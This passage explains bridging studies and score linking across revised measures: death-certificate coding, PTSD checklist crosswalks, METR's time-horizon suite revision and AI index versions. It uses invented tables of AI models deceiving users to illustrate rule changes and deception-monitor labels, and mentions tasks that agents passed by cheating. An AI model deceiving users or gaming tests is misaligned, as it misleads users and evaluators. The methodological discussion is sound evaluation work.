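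Some of those 126 changes may not come from the new definition. Unlike the text of a death certificate, a person's answer to a question can change from one time to the next. *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a review of how clinicians assess and treat the condition, explains that Hoge and colleagues gave soldiers two separate checklists and controlled for the order. This keeps the two measurements independent, but a soldier can then gain or lose a diagnosis just by answering a similar question differently. *Comparison of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Checklist Instruments* found that answers to seven pairs of nearly identical questions on two such checklists agreed imperfectly, with a weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for close answers) of only 0.70 to 0.78.

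*Approximating a DSM-5 Diagnosis of PTSD using DSM-IV Criteria* describes how 9,193 soldiers in the Army's study of risk and resilience completed one questionnaire that blended the symptoms from both editions, rather than separate checklists. A blended questionnaire is better for isolating the effect of the criteria, because a soldier can't contradict himself where both definitions use the same answer, but separate checklists are better for predicting what will happen when clinics replace one form with another.

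In a smaller study, *Comparison of DSM-5 and proposed ICD-11 criteria for PTSD*, Kuester, Köhler and colleagues (2017) gave questionnaires to 100 members of the German armed forces who were seeking treatment. The number who met the criteria was 56 under both DSM-IV and DSM-5, but 11 people lost the diagnosis under DSM-5 and 11 others gained it. Kappa was 0.55, which the researchers called satisfactory. The questionnaires also differed in when they counted a symptom. On the DSM-IV form it had to occur at least "once in a while", while on the DSM-5 form it had to bother the person at least "moderately". The 22 changes therefore combine the effects of the criteria, the form and inconsistent answers, which the counts alone can't separate.

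### A worked example with AI transcripts

Suppose an evaluator revises the definition of deception in an AI test. The old rule counted any false statement to the user. The new one ignores trivial falsehoods but also counts important omissions. A grader applies both rules to the same 1,000 stored transcripts, with these invented results:

| | New rule: deceptive | New rule: not deceptive | Total |
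|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule: deceptive | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Old rule: not deceptive | 32 | 888 | 920 |
| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

The comparability ratio is 82/80, or about 1.03, so the deception rate hardly changes. The two rules agree on 93.8% of transcripts, but kappa is only about 0.58. Of the 80 old cases, 30, or 38%, no longer count as deception. If the developer had used those 80 transcripts to train a deception monitor, more than a third of them would now have the wrong label.

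How precise is the ratio? Both counts come from the same transcripts, so the evaluator needs the standard error for paired data:

SE(C) ≈ C × √((b + c) / (D_old × D_new))

Here b is the number of cases that only the old rule includes, and c is the number that only the new rule includes. In the example,

SE(C) ≈ 1.025 × √((30 + 32) / (80 × 82)) ≈ 0.10

A 95% confidence interval for the ratio therefore runs from about 0.83 to 1.22. The new rule could lower the count by as much as a sixth or raise it by as much as a fifth, and 1,000 transcripts are too few to determine the direction. The evidence that individual cases changed is much stronger, since the interval for the share of old cases lost runs from 27% to 48%.

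The formula accounts for the two counts sharing most of their cases. For separate samples, the variance of ln C would be approximately 1/D_old + 1/D_new. With paired data, the evaluator subtracts 2a/(D_old × D_new), where a is the number of cases that both rules include, which leaves (b + c)/(D_old × D_new). Cases on which the rules agree add no uncertainty. If the evaluator had applied each rule to a different set of 1,000 transcripts, the standard error would have been about 0.15.

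Anderson and colleagues used software that makes the same kind of approximation. They report a standard error of 0.0018 for pneumonia, and the formula gives 0.0017 with the counts from the larger final file.

Quadrupling the number of transcripts would halve the standard error, but only if the new ones are independent. A thousand transcripts from 20 scenarios contain less information than a thousand from 500 scenarios, because a rule that changes the verdict in one run of a scenario will probably change it in the others. The evaluator can allow for this by repeatedly drawing whole scenarios instead of single transcripts at random, and recalculating the ratio each time.

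Grader noise may also cause some of the disagreement. If two runs under the old rule each flagged 80 transcripts but had only 70 in common, about 10 of the 30 lost cases might have dropped out in a second run under the old rule.

### Adding up the errors

An adjusted count has two sources of error, one in the old count and one in the ratio. If the old count comes from other cases than those in the bridging study, their relative errors combine roughly as

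(relative error of adjusted count)² ≈ (relative error of D_old)² + (relative error of C)²

The Wisconsin Department of Health Services left chance variation in the number of deaths out of its instructions to users. Its example multiplies the state's 317 septicemia deaths in 1998 by a ratio of 1.19 to get 379, then compares this with 376 deaths in 1999. The guide gives the adjusted figure a 95% range of 375.3 to 382.7, which reflects only the error in the ratio. But a single state's count also varies by chance from year to year, with a standard deviation of roughly its square root. When this variation is included for both years, differences of up to about 56 deaths are compatible with no change in risk. If there had been 390 deaths in 1999, a user who followed the guide would have treated them as a real increase.

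For the AI test, suppose an older model that wasn't in the bridging study had 40 deceptive runs out of 500 under the old rule. Multiplying by the ratio gives an estimate of 41 under the new rule, but the 95% interval runs from about 26 to 56, so the estimate is less certain than the small adjustment suggests.

### Comparing groups when the rule changed between them

A ratio that is right for a whole population can be badly wrong for part of it. In the preliminary study of deaths, the ratio for stroke and related diseases was 1.06 across all ages but 0.47 for infants. ICD-9 included a type of brain damage from lack of oxygen in this category, and ICD-10 moved it for newborns only. The infant ratio comes from 163 deaths under ICD-9 and 77 under ICD-10, too few to affect the national figure. Although the coding rules are mostly the same for everyone, groups differ in what their members die of,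 and CDC cautions that the ratios may not be suitable for figures by age, race or sex.

The problem becomes worse if one group has more of its cases under the old version. Richardson considered studies of workers exposed to some hazard. Exposure was often heavier in earlier decades, so exposed workers' deaths are more likely than other workers' deaths to have ICD-9 codes. For renal failure, ICD-9 captures only 72% of the deaths that ICD-10 does. Suppose exposure really doubles the risk. If all the exposed workers' deaths had ICD-9 codes and all the others had ICD-10 codes, the study would find a relative risk of about 1.4. With the versions reversed, it would find about 2.8.

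Those are the extremes, but if 80% of one group's deaths and 20% of the other's have ICD-9 codes, the estimate is still 18% too low or 22% too high. The bias largely disappears when both groups have the same mix of versions. For lung cancer, the bias is at most about 2%, because the two revisions classify nearly all those deaths the same way.

AI evaluators create the same situation whenever they compare last year's model under the old rule with this year's model under the new rule. Suppose the 1,000 transcripts above came from two models. Model A tells many trivial falsehoods, and Model B more often leaves out important facts.

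| | Old rule | New rule | Both rules | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 500 transcripts | 40 | 28 | 22 | 0.70 |
| Model B, 500 transcripts | 40 | 54 | 28 | 1.35 |
| Together | 80 | 82 | 50 | 1.03 |

Under the old rule, both models deceive the user in 8% of runs. Under the new rule, the rates are 5.6% for Model A and 10.8% for Model B, so Model B deceives the user almost twice as often. If the developer published Model A's result under the old rule and Model B's under the new one, the rates would be 8% and 10.8%, and Model B would appear only 35% worse. Multiplying Model A's old rate by the overall ratio of new to old rates would raise it to 8.2% and make the comparison less accurate, because Model A's own ratio is 0.7.

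Richardson recommends recoding every certificate under one revision for causes of death that the two revisions classify very differently. Researchers who can't obtain the certificates can compare groups only within the years when one revision was in use, which leaves them with fewer deaths and a shorter period. Similarly, an AI evaluator with stored transcripts should regrade both models' transcripts under one standard. If Model A's transcripts no longer exist, a ratio from models that behave like it is a better guide than the overall ratio, provided the evaluator reports how few models it comes from.

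Richardson's analysis depended on the public file of double-coded deaths, because a table of ratios doesn't show which deaths changed category. Miniño and Anderson kept the 21,290 records that had no ICD-10 code in the file, so that users could check whether those deaths differed from the rest. An AI evaluator could release a similar file with one line for each transcript, giving the model, the scenario, the old verdict and the new one.

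## Running old and new AI test suites on the same models

When a revision changes the tasks in an AI test suite, evaluators need results from the same models on both versions, because they can't re-score a model on tasks it has never attempted. Statisticians don't have this problem with old death certificates, which they can code under new rules. When METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it published old and new estimates for some of the same models, so we can treat the change as a bridging study.

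A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. For most tasks, METR sets the length to the geometric mean of the times paid professionals took in successful attempts. The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent works, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's horizon can rise because the model solves more tasks, because tasks of a given length have become easier, or because someone has raised the estimates of how long people take.

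### What changed in January 2026

| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks that take people 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with a measured human time | 6 | 5 |
| Software that runs the tests | Vivaria | Inspect |
| Models with an estimate at the time | 33 | 14 |

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Of the revised tasks, 27 had a new definition, 13 had a new estimate of human time, and 13 had both. The other 102 tasks are identical in both versions and make up less than half of the new suite. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or tasks that an agent could easily pass by cheating. METR also moved from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

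The additional long tasks made the estimates for the best models more precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 used to be 4.4 times the estimate, and is now 2.3 times. But METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relies on estimates for the rest, and the confidence intervals don't include the error in those estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time.

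### Fourteen of 33 models

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had an old estimate. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the scaffold, and some models had been so far behind the best ones at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. The missing models are therefore disproportionately old or weak, just as the death certificates that the American software rejected were disproportionately unusual.

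METR ran GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew the models. These runs didn't yet use Inspect, so both models' results come from the old infrastructure.

METR's table of changes gives both estimates for seven models. The estimates and their 95% confidence intervals are in minutes.

| Model | Change | Old estimate | New estimate | Old interval | New interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
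| GPT-4 0314 | −35% | 5.4 | 3.5 | 2.5–10.3 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 1106 | −57% | 8.5 | 3.6 | 4.0–16.1 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +7% | 56 | 60 | 28–94 | 32–106 |
| o3 | +29% | 94 | 121 | 48–165 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +18% | 86 | 101 | 44–144 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | +55% | 138 | 214 | 68–281 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11% | 289 | 320 | 110–1,268 | 170–729 |

The new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, as METR points out, though the estimate for GPT-4 1106 falls just below its interval. This is weak reassurance because the old intervals account for the possibility of drawing an entirely different set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their estimates should differ by much less than the intervals allow.

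Comparisons between models changed as well. GPT-4 1106 had a horizon 57% longer than the earlier GPT-4 0314 on the old suite, but the two are practically equal on the new one. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and is 1.5 times GPT-5's on the new one. Mixing old and new estimates could reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an old estimate of 173 minutes, compared with 138 for GPT-5, but it would look worse than its predecessor if a reader compared that old estimate with GPT-5's new one of 214 minutes. METR added a new estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few days after the release.

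### Why one ratio can't convert the estimates

The geometric mean of the seven ratios of new to old is 0.96, which is close to no change, but the estimates for some models changed much more. Multiplying GPT-5's old estimate by 0.96 gives 133 minutes instead of the 214 that METR measured. The same calculation for GPT-4 1106 gives 8.2 minutes instead of 3.6.

The seven ratios vary too much for their average to predict an eighth model's ratio well. On a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is 0.45, and the 95% range for another model runs from about 0.3 to 3.1. A two-hour horizon on the old suite could therefore correspond to anything from 36 minutes to more than six hours on the new one. The five models from 2025 have a mean ratio of 1.23 and a narrower range, 0.8 to 1.9. That mean might be good enough to roughly adjust the estimate for another 2025 model, but it would move the GPT-4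 estimates in the wrong direction.

The weakest models probably changed most because their horizons are hard to estimate precisely. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that the difficulty of a task for AI rises fairly steadily with the time it takes humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A model that solves half of the four-minute tasks may therefore solve nearly half of the twenty-minute ones, and a small change in its results can change its estimated horizon a lot. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this flat range, their estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The fall from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes may reflect only a slight difference in measured ability.

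Repairing an easy task can reduce a strong model's horizon. METR tested this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it drops to 50% success at a longer task length.

### Separating the infrastructure from the tasks

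METR changed the tasks and the infrastructure together, so the seven pairs of estimates can't separate the two effects. To isolate the infrastructure, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. It also ran three of these models on the new tasks in both systems. Together, the runs give the following horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
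|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | | |

The new tasks clearly account for o3's increase. Changing the tasks raised its horizon by 23% on Vivaria and by 53% on Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. The effect of changing either the tasks or the infrastructure therefore depends on which version of the other the evaluator uses. Some of this variation may be a real interaction, for instance if Inspect's scaffold was poorly suited to a few tasks that METR later removed, and some is noise from one run to the next.

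METR concludes that infrastructure explains a relatively small share of the changes. The new tasks support this, since the three models' estimates differ by only a few minutes between infrastructures. Results vary more on the old tasks, where GPT-4o's horizon fell by 35% on Inspect and Sonnet 4.5's rose by 34%. The five horizons fell by about 6% on average, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 33% to a rise of 31%, which is too wide to rule out a sizeable effect.

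Comparing success rates is more sensitive than comparing horizons, because it uses every task and doesn't depend on where a curve crosses 50%. METR compared each model's success on the same tasks in the two systems and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. It suspects these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompts. Across the five models, 51 tasks had higher average scores in Vivaria and 31 in Inspect. METR attributes this difference mostly to the same two models.

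Even a modest difference in success can produce a large difference in horizon. Using METR's formula with a slope β of 0.6, a model whose success rate at its old horizon drops from 50% to 45% has a new horizon of

h_new = h_old × e^(ln(0.45/0.55)/0.6) ≈ 0.72 × h_old

A loss of five percentage points therefore reduces the horizon by 28%.

In an early run, METR tested GPT-4 0314 on the new tasks in Vivaria, so the move to Inspect can't have caused its 35% fall.

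### Faster growth from the same models

METR also compared how fast horizons have grown. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. The doubling time is therefore about 20% shorter on the new suite, and the growth rate, which is inversely proportional to it, is 26% higher (165.3/130.8 − 1). METR describes progress as "20% more rapid", but that figure is the change in doubling time.

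| Models included | Old doubling time | New doubling time | Old growth per year | New growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold | 17-fold |
| Since 2019, spliced | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6-fold |

Extrapolating the two trends since 2023 from the same model gives forecasts that differ by a factor of 2.2 after two years, even though the revision didn't make any model more capable.

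The older models account for most of the difference. Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times that of GPT-4 1106 on the old suite and 89 times on the new one. On a logarithmic scale, nearly nine tenths of this increase comes from the fall in GPT-4's estimate, and the rest from the rise in Opus 4.5's. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether a 2023 model could manage eight-minute tasks or only four-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time humans take is a poor guide to difficulty for tasks in this range.

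METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall, which may well be right, but the new trend is partly a trend in a different quantity. METR's old and new sets of models since 2023 also overlap only partly. An analyst could remove this difference by recalculating the old trend with only the models in the new set, using the data METR has published for both versions.

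Some other choices affect the doubling time less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the uncertainty in human times in several ways. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. If all horizons rise by a similar percentage, the trend stays the same. The January revision changed the trend because it lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones.

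#### The spliced series

The doubling time for the full series from 2019 was 196 days both before and after the revision, but METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used the old ones in both trends. This in effect assumes a comparability ratio of 1 for the three earliest models, although the nearest models that were tested on both versions had ratios of 0.65 and 0.42.

Those three points strongly affect the slope because they are at one end of the line. At a doubling time of 196 days, the series of roughly 2,500 days contains 12.8 doublings. If re-running the early models had halved their horizons, there would be one more doubling, and the doubling time would fall to about 182 days. The unchanged figure of 196 days is therefore poor evidence that the revision did not affect the long-term trend. METR also notes that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well.

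A reader can also attribute a difference in growth rates to the new suite when it comes from comparing different periods. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presented faster progress as the main news from the revision. It reported that time horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and contrasted this with METR's old estimate of a doubling every seven months. That estimate covered the whole period since 2019, and the new suite gives the same figure for that period. The old suite had already shown tenfold annual growth for models since 2024.

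### Other AI tests that changed versions

The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, which it changed three times in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September and said it had held back updates to keep the index stable while companies launched major models. The new version added two tests and dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test that the best models had nearly mastered. According to the change log on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, version 4.3 followed on 7 September, replacing one test and upgrading another. The firm had published its assessment of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the index score in that article was two versions out of date a week later.

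Version 5 came out on 27 October. Only four of its nine tests are unchanged from the previous version, and they account for 35% of the total weight. The other 65% is new and revised tests, including HLE-Diamond. In the announcement, Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best model and the best open-weights model had widened from 3 points to 12.

*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese site DoNews, puts the gap between the leading model and the leading open-weights model at 3 points under version 4.3, and links the increase under version 5 to changes in the tests and their weighting. That explanation is plausible, but comparing the two gaps only partly compares the same models, because different models may lead under each version. Under version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and the open-weights leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46,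 but Kimi's developer hadn't yet released the weights. The best model with released weights scored 32, which is 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Versions of a composite index are easier to compare than versions of a single test, because some of the component tests can carry over. Four tests continue into version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, so the firm can score an older model under that version by running it on only the other five. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* still describes 14 retired tests, which would help anyone who wanted to run a new model on an old version. Along with version 5, the firm launched a separate Progress Index that places models on one continuous scale over time, so the main index can change whenever users' needs do.

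ARC Prize published a complete overlap for only one model, GPT-6 Astra, reporting its results in both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. The safety benchmark AILuminate changed both its prompts and its grader between versions 0.5 and 1.0. To separate the effects of the two changes, an evaluator would need to have the same chatbots answer both sets of prompts and score every answer with both graders.

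When nobody planned an overlap, researchers can look for models that already have results on several tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, uses many existing results to place different benchmarks on one scale. This costs far less than running models again, but existing results can't isolate the effect of a scaffold or a grader if each benchmark has its own.

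METR soon needed another revision. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, and METR has warned on its results page since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Human judgement therefore affects any comparison with Time Horizon 1.1, along with the tasks and the infrastructure.

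### How to plan an overlap

Evaluators should begin with the results they can recalculate from stored runs. For 13 of the tasks METR revised, only the human completion time changed, so evaluators could calculate the effect of those changes before running any models again.

The models run on both suites should cover the whole range of scores, because scores for METR's weakest and strongest models moved in opposite directions. They should come from several companies and include any model whose old result still supports a decision, such as which safeguards a developer applies. If evaluators care mainly about recent models, adding a few more of those is more useful than widening the range. The ratios for METR's five 2025 models had a standard deviation of about 15%, so nine such models would give an average with a standard error of about 5%.

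**Varying one factor at a time.** Running every model on every combination of factors would be expensive, so a few models can go through all the combinations while the rest are run only on the old version and the new one.

| Models | Old tasks, old infrastructure | Old tasks, new infrastructure | New tasks, old infrastructure | New tasks, new infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or four, from weak to strong | Stored runs | Run | Run | Run |
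| Others still available | Stored runs | | | Run |
| Models about to be retired | Stored runs | | Run | Run if it is ready |

For at least one model, evaluators should also repeat some of the old tasks on the old infrastructure. If the scores differ from the stored results, either scores vary that much between identical runs or the company has changed the model or its service since the first run.

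Reusing stored runs can save a lot of work. In METR's revision, 115 tasks kept the same definition. A model with stored results for all the old tasks would need runs on only the other 113 to complete the new suite on the old infrastructure. On the new infrastructure, it would need runs on 283 distinct task versions to cover both suites. At six runs each, the total across both infrastructures is 2,376 runs, compared with 3,756 if the evaluator started afresh for each remaining combination of suite and infrastructure.

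**Choosing the number of runs.** METR usually runs a model six to eight times on each task. Whether more runs help depends on the comparison. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a model behaves this way on a suite of 170 tasks and succeeds half the time on the mixed third. The table gives the standard error of a measured difference in success rate, in percentage points.

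| Runs per task | Same tasks on two infrastructures | Two separate sets of 170 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 4.5 |

More runs steadily reduce the error when both sides of a comparison use the same tasks, but they soon stop helping when the tasks differ, because most of the uncertainty then comes from which tasks are in each set. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs were also largely redundant across METR's data as a whole. All of an AI model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas a statistical model that treated runs as independent predicted about 60%. Evaluators should therefore spend their budget on repeated runs when they test infrastructure, and on additional tasks when they compare suites. Keeping more old tasks in the new suite also reduces the error, provided the old tasks still work.

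**Testing models before they are retired.** METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so an evaluator should start running the draft tasks as soon as a company announces a retirement date. The quickest way is to use infrastructure that already works with that model and begin with tasks that have no stored results. If some draft tasks later change, the evaluator can drop them from the comparison and keep the rest.

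## Linking scores through shared items

An evaluator can't always run old models on a new test. If the old and new versions share some tasks, as METR's two suites shared 102, the evaluator can use the results on those tasks to link the scores of models that were run on different versions. The makers of the SAT, the American college admissions test, began linking its editions through shared questions in 1941, and clinical researchers later used such methods to convert scores between questionnaires written for DSM-IV and DSM-5.

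### Equating and weaker linking

Linking is any conversion of scores from one test to another. Equating is the strictest form and allows a converted score to replace a real one for any purpose. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, lists six requirements for it. Both versions of the test must measure the same quality, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. Test-takers at any level of ability should have no reason to prefer one version. The conversion should be the same whichever group supplies the data, and converting a score to the other version and back should return the original score. Moses describes these requirements as aspirations that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly.

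Using different scaffolds for two versions of an AI test is enough to violate the requirement of equal conditions. The scores can still be linked, but the conversion may hold only for models similar to those whose scores were used to create it.

People often confuse equating with prediction. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each version's scores, the simplest equating formula is

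e(x) = μ_new + (σ_new/σ_old)(x − μ_old)

Prediction multiplies the equating slope by the correlation between the two versions. Suppose both versions have a standard deviation of 10 and the correlation is 0.8. For someone 20 points above average on the old version, equating gives a new score 20 points above average, and prediction gives 16. The prediction is the better guess for that person. But predicted scores are less spread out than real ones, so a researcher who used them to count severe cases would find too few. Predicting the old score from 16 also gives 12.8 instead of the original 20.

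A conversion needs something that connects the two versions, and each kind of connection depends on an assumption.

| What connects the versions | How testers collect the data | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The same test-takers | Everyone takes both versions | Taking one version doesn't affect results on the other |
| The same population | Testers assign people to versions at random | The groups are large enough to be equally able |
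| The same items | Different groups take each version, and both take the anchor items | Equally able test-takers find the anchors equally hard in both versions |

Randomly assigning candidates to the old or new version works for exams taken by thousands of people. AI evaluators have too few models for this, so they have to run the same models on both versions or rely on anchor tasks that appear in both.

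### The PTSD Checklist crosswalk

People who fill in the PTSD Checklist rate how much each symptom has bothered them in the past month. The DSM-IV version has 17 questions scored from 1 to 5, so totals range from 17 to 85. The DSM-5 version has 20 questions scored from 0 to 4, so totals range from 0 to 80. Three questions are new, and 13 of the other 17 have new wording. The National Center for PTSD, a US government centre, warned that scores on the two versions "cannot be used interchangeably".

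Moshier, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Crosswalk for the PTSD Checklist*, built a conversion table from 1,003 American veterans who had completed both versions. They used a random 800 to calculate the table and kept the other 203 to test it. Their method, equipercentile linking, matches scores that have the same rank:

e(x) = G⁻¹(F(x))

F(x) is the share of people who score x or lower on the old version, and G is the same function for the new one. If 70% of the veterans score 55 or lower on the old version, the table converts 55 to the new score that 70% of them score at or below. Unlike the formula with means and standard deviations, this method allows the conversion to be curved, but it needs more data. With 800 people and 69 possible old scores, there are fewer than 12 people per score on average, so Moshier and colleagues first smoothed the distributions to remove irregularities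 due to chance.

The formula matches the two distributions whether or not the tests have anything in common, so it could even convert people's heights into spelling scores. The conversion therefore needed to be checked on the 203 veterans left out of the calculation. Their converted and actual scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.96, on a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when the two are identical. The converted scores also agreed with clinicians' diagnoses almost as well as the actual scores did, with a kappa of 0.57 compared with 0.59.

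Almost 59% of those veterans had PTSD, so the table might have failed in a healthier population. *Comparison of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Checklist Instruments* tested it on 1,921 service members and veterans, about 15% of whom had probable PTSD. Converted scores averaged 12.9 and actual scores 13.5, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95. That is close enough for studying averages in a large military sample.

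#### What the table can't do for one patient

Wyant, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the PTSD Checklist-Civilian and PTSD Checklist for DSM-5 crosswalk*, tested the table on 298 service members and veterans with traumatic brain injuries. The average error was 0.07 points, but the errors had a standard deviation of 8.29. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% lie within 16 points of the average. A patient with a converted score of 30 could therefore have a real score from 14 to 46, on either side of the recommended cutoff of 31 to 33. The intraclass correlation was still 0.95, because patients differ from one another by much more than the typical error.

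A total score also leaves out which symptoms a person has. Two patients with the same old total get the same converted score, though only one may have the avoidance symptom that DSM-5 requires. In the sample of 1,921, 20% of those who met the DSM-IV criteria did not meet the DSM-5 criteria.

Some of this error comes from people answering near-identical questions inconsistently, not from the crosswalk. In the larger study, new wording clearly added to the disagreement for only one question, about feeling that one's future will be cut short. The new checklist replaced it with a question about strong negative beliefs, and the weighted kappa between answers to the two was 0.52.

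The order of the checklists also affected the results. In all four groups, more people had probable PTSD on whichever checklist came first. In one group, 18.7% did on the first checklist and 15.5% on the second. If researchers had always given the old checklist first, their conversion would have included this difference. AI evaluators can avoid this problem by starting every run without any memory of earlier ones.

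Wyant and colleagues also found an average error of −4.09 points among Black participants, whereas Moshier and colleagues found no difference in accuracy by racial minority status. The published figures suggest that the Wyant study included only 30 to 40 Black participants, and with many subgroups to check, one such result could be chance. But if the error is real, using the table to compare Black and white veterans before and after the switch would show a false change in the gap between them.

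#### The PROsetta Stone project

Researchers measure depression with many competing questionnaires. The PROsetta Stone project (PRO means "patient-reported outcome") links them to one scale so that researchers can combine studies that used different ones. For example, *Establishing a common metric for depressive symptoms* (2014) linked three common questionnaires to the depression scale of PROMIS, a set of American health measures on which 50 is average and 10 points are one standard deviation.

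*Linking scores with patient-reported health outcome instruments* (Schalet, Lim and colleagues) compares three linking methods for one of these questionnaires, the PHQ-9. In the paper's first sample, a PHQ-9 score of 7 converts to between 55.8 and 56.5, depending on the method, while a score of 0 converts to between 35.4 and 38.2. More than a fifth of the sample scored 0, and the PHQ-9 can't distinguish between these people, so the result depends more on the method. AI tests have the same weakness at the lowest and highest scores. If five models score 100% on the old version of a test, no conversion can rank them on the new one.

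### Item response models

Equipercentile linking uses total scores. An item response model describes each question or task separately, so it can connect versions that share only some of them. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a test-taker passes an item is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's level of the quality being measured, and b is the item's difficulty, the level at which the chance of passing is 50%. The discrimination, a, determines how quickly that chance rises with θ. (METR's time horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of human completion time in place of b.)

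*A conversion crosswalk for the UCLA PTSD Reaction Index* fitted such models to the DSM-IV and DSM-5 versions of a questionnaire for children. The discriminations ranged from 0.57 to 2.08 on the old version and from 0.73 to 2.11 on the new one. A person one unit above the difficulty of a pass-or-fail item would pass it 64% of the time if its discrimination were 0.57 and 89% of the time if it were 2.08. The item with the higher discrimination provides much more information about people near that level.

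The scale of θ has no natural zero or unit. Software usually sets them from whichever group took the test, so the same task appears easier when the group is stronger. If an evaluator calibrates the old version on 2025's models and the new one on 2026's, the difficulties of the shared tasks will differ even if the tasks don't. Mean-sigma linking uses this difference to connect the scales:

A = SD(b_new)/SD(b_old)

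B = mean(b_new) − A × mean(b_old)

A level θ on the old scale then becomes Aθ + B on the new one. Old difficulties convert the same way, and old discriminations are divided by A. These changes cancel out in the formula for P, so the predicted chance of passing each item stays the same.

#### A worked example with four anchors

Suppose four anchor tasks appear in both versions of a hacking test. The last column of the table below shows what happens if the fourth task becomes one unit easier because the new scaffold displays a file that agents previously had to find.

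| Anchor task | Old difficulty | New difficulty | New difficulty with the file displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Standard deviation | 1.118 | 1.342 | 1.043 |

With four sound anchors, A = 1.342/1.118 = 1.20 and B = −0.20 − 1.20 × 0.50 = −0.80. An old model with a level of 1.5 converts to 1.20 × 1.5 − 0.80 = 1.0, so it is equal to a new model that scores 1.0.

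With the changed anchor, A falls to 0.93 and B to −0.92, and the old model's score converts to 0.48. Its predicted success on a new task with difficulty 1.0 and discrimination 1 drops from 50% to 37%. The new model now appears about half a unit better than the old one, although neither has changed.

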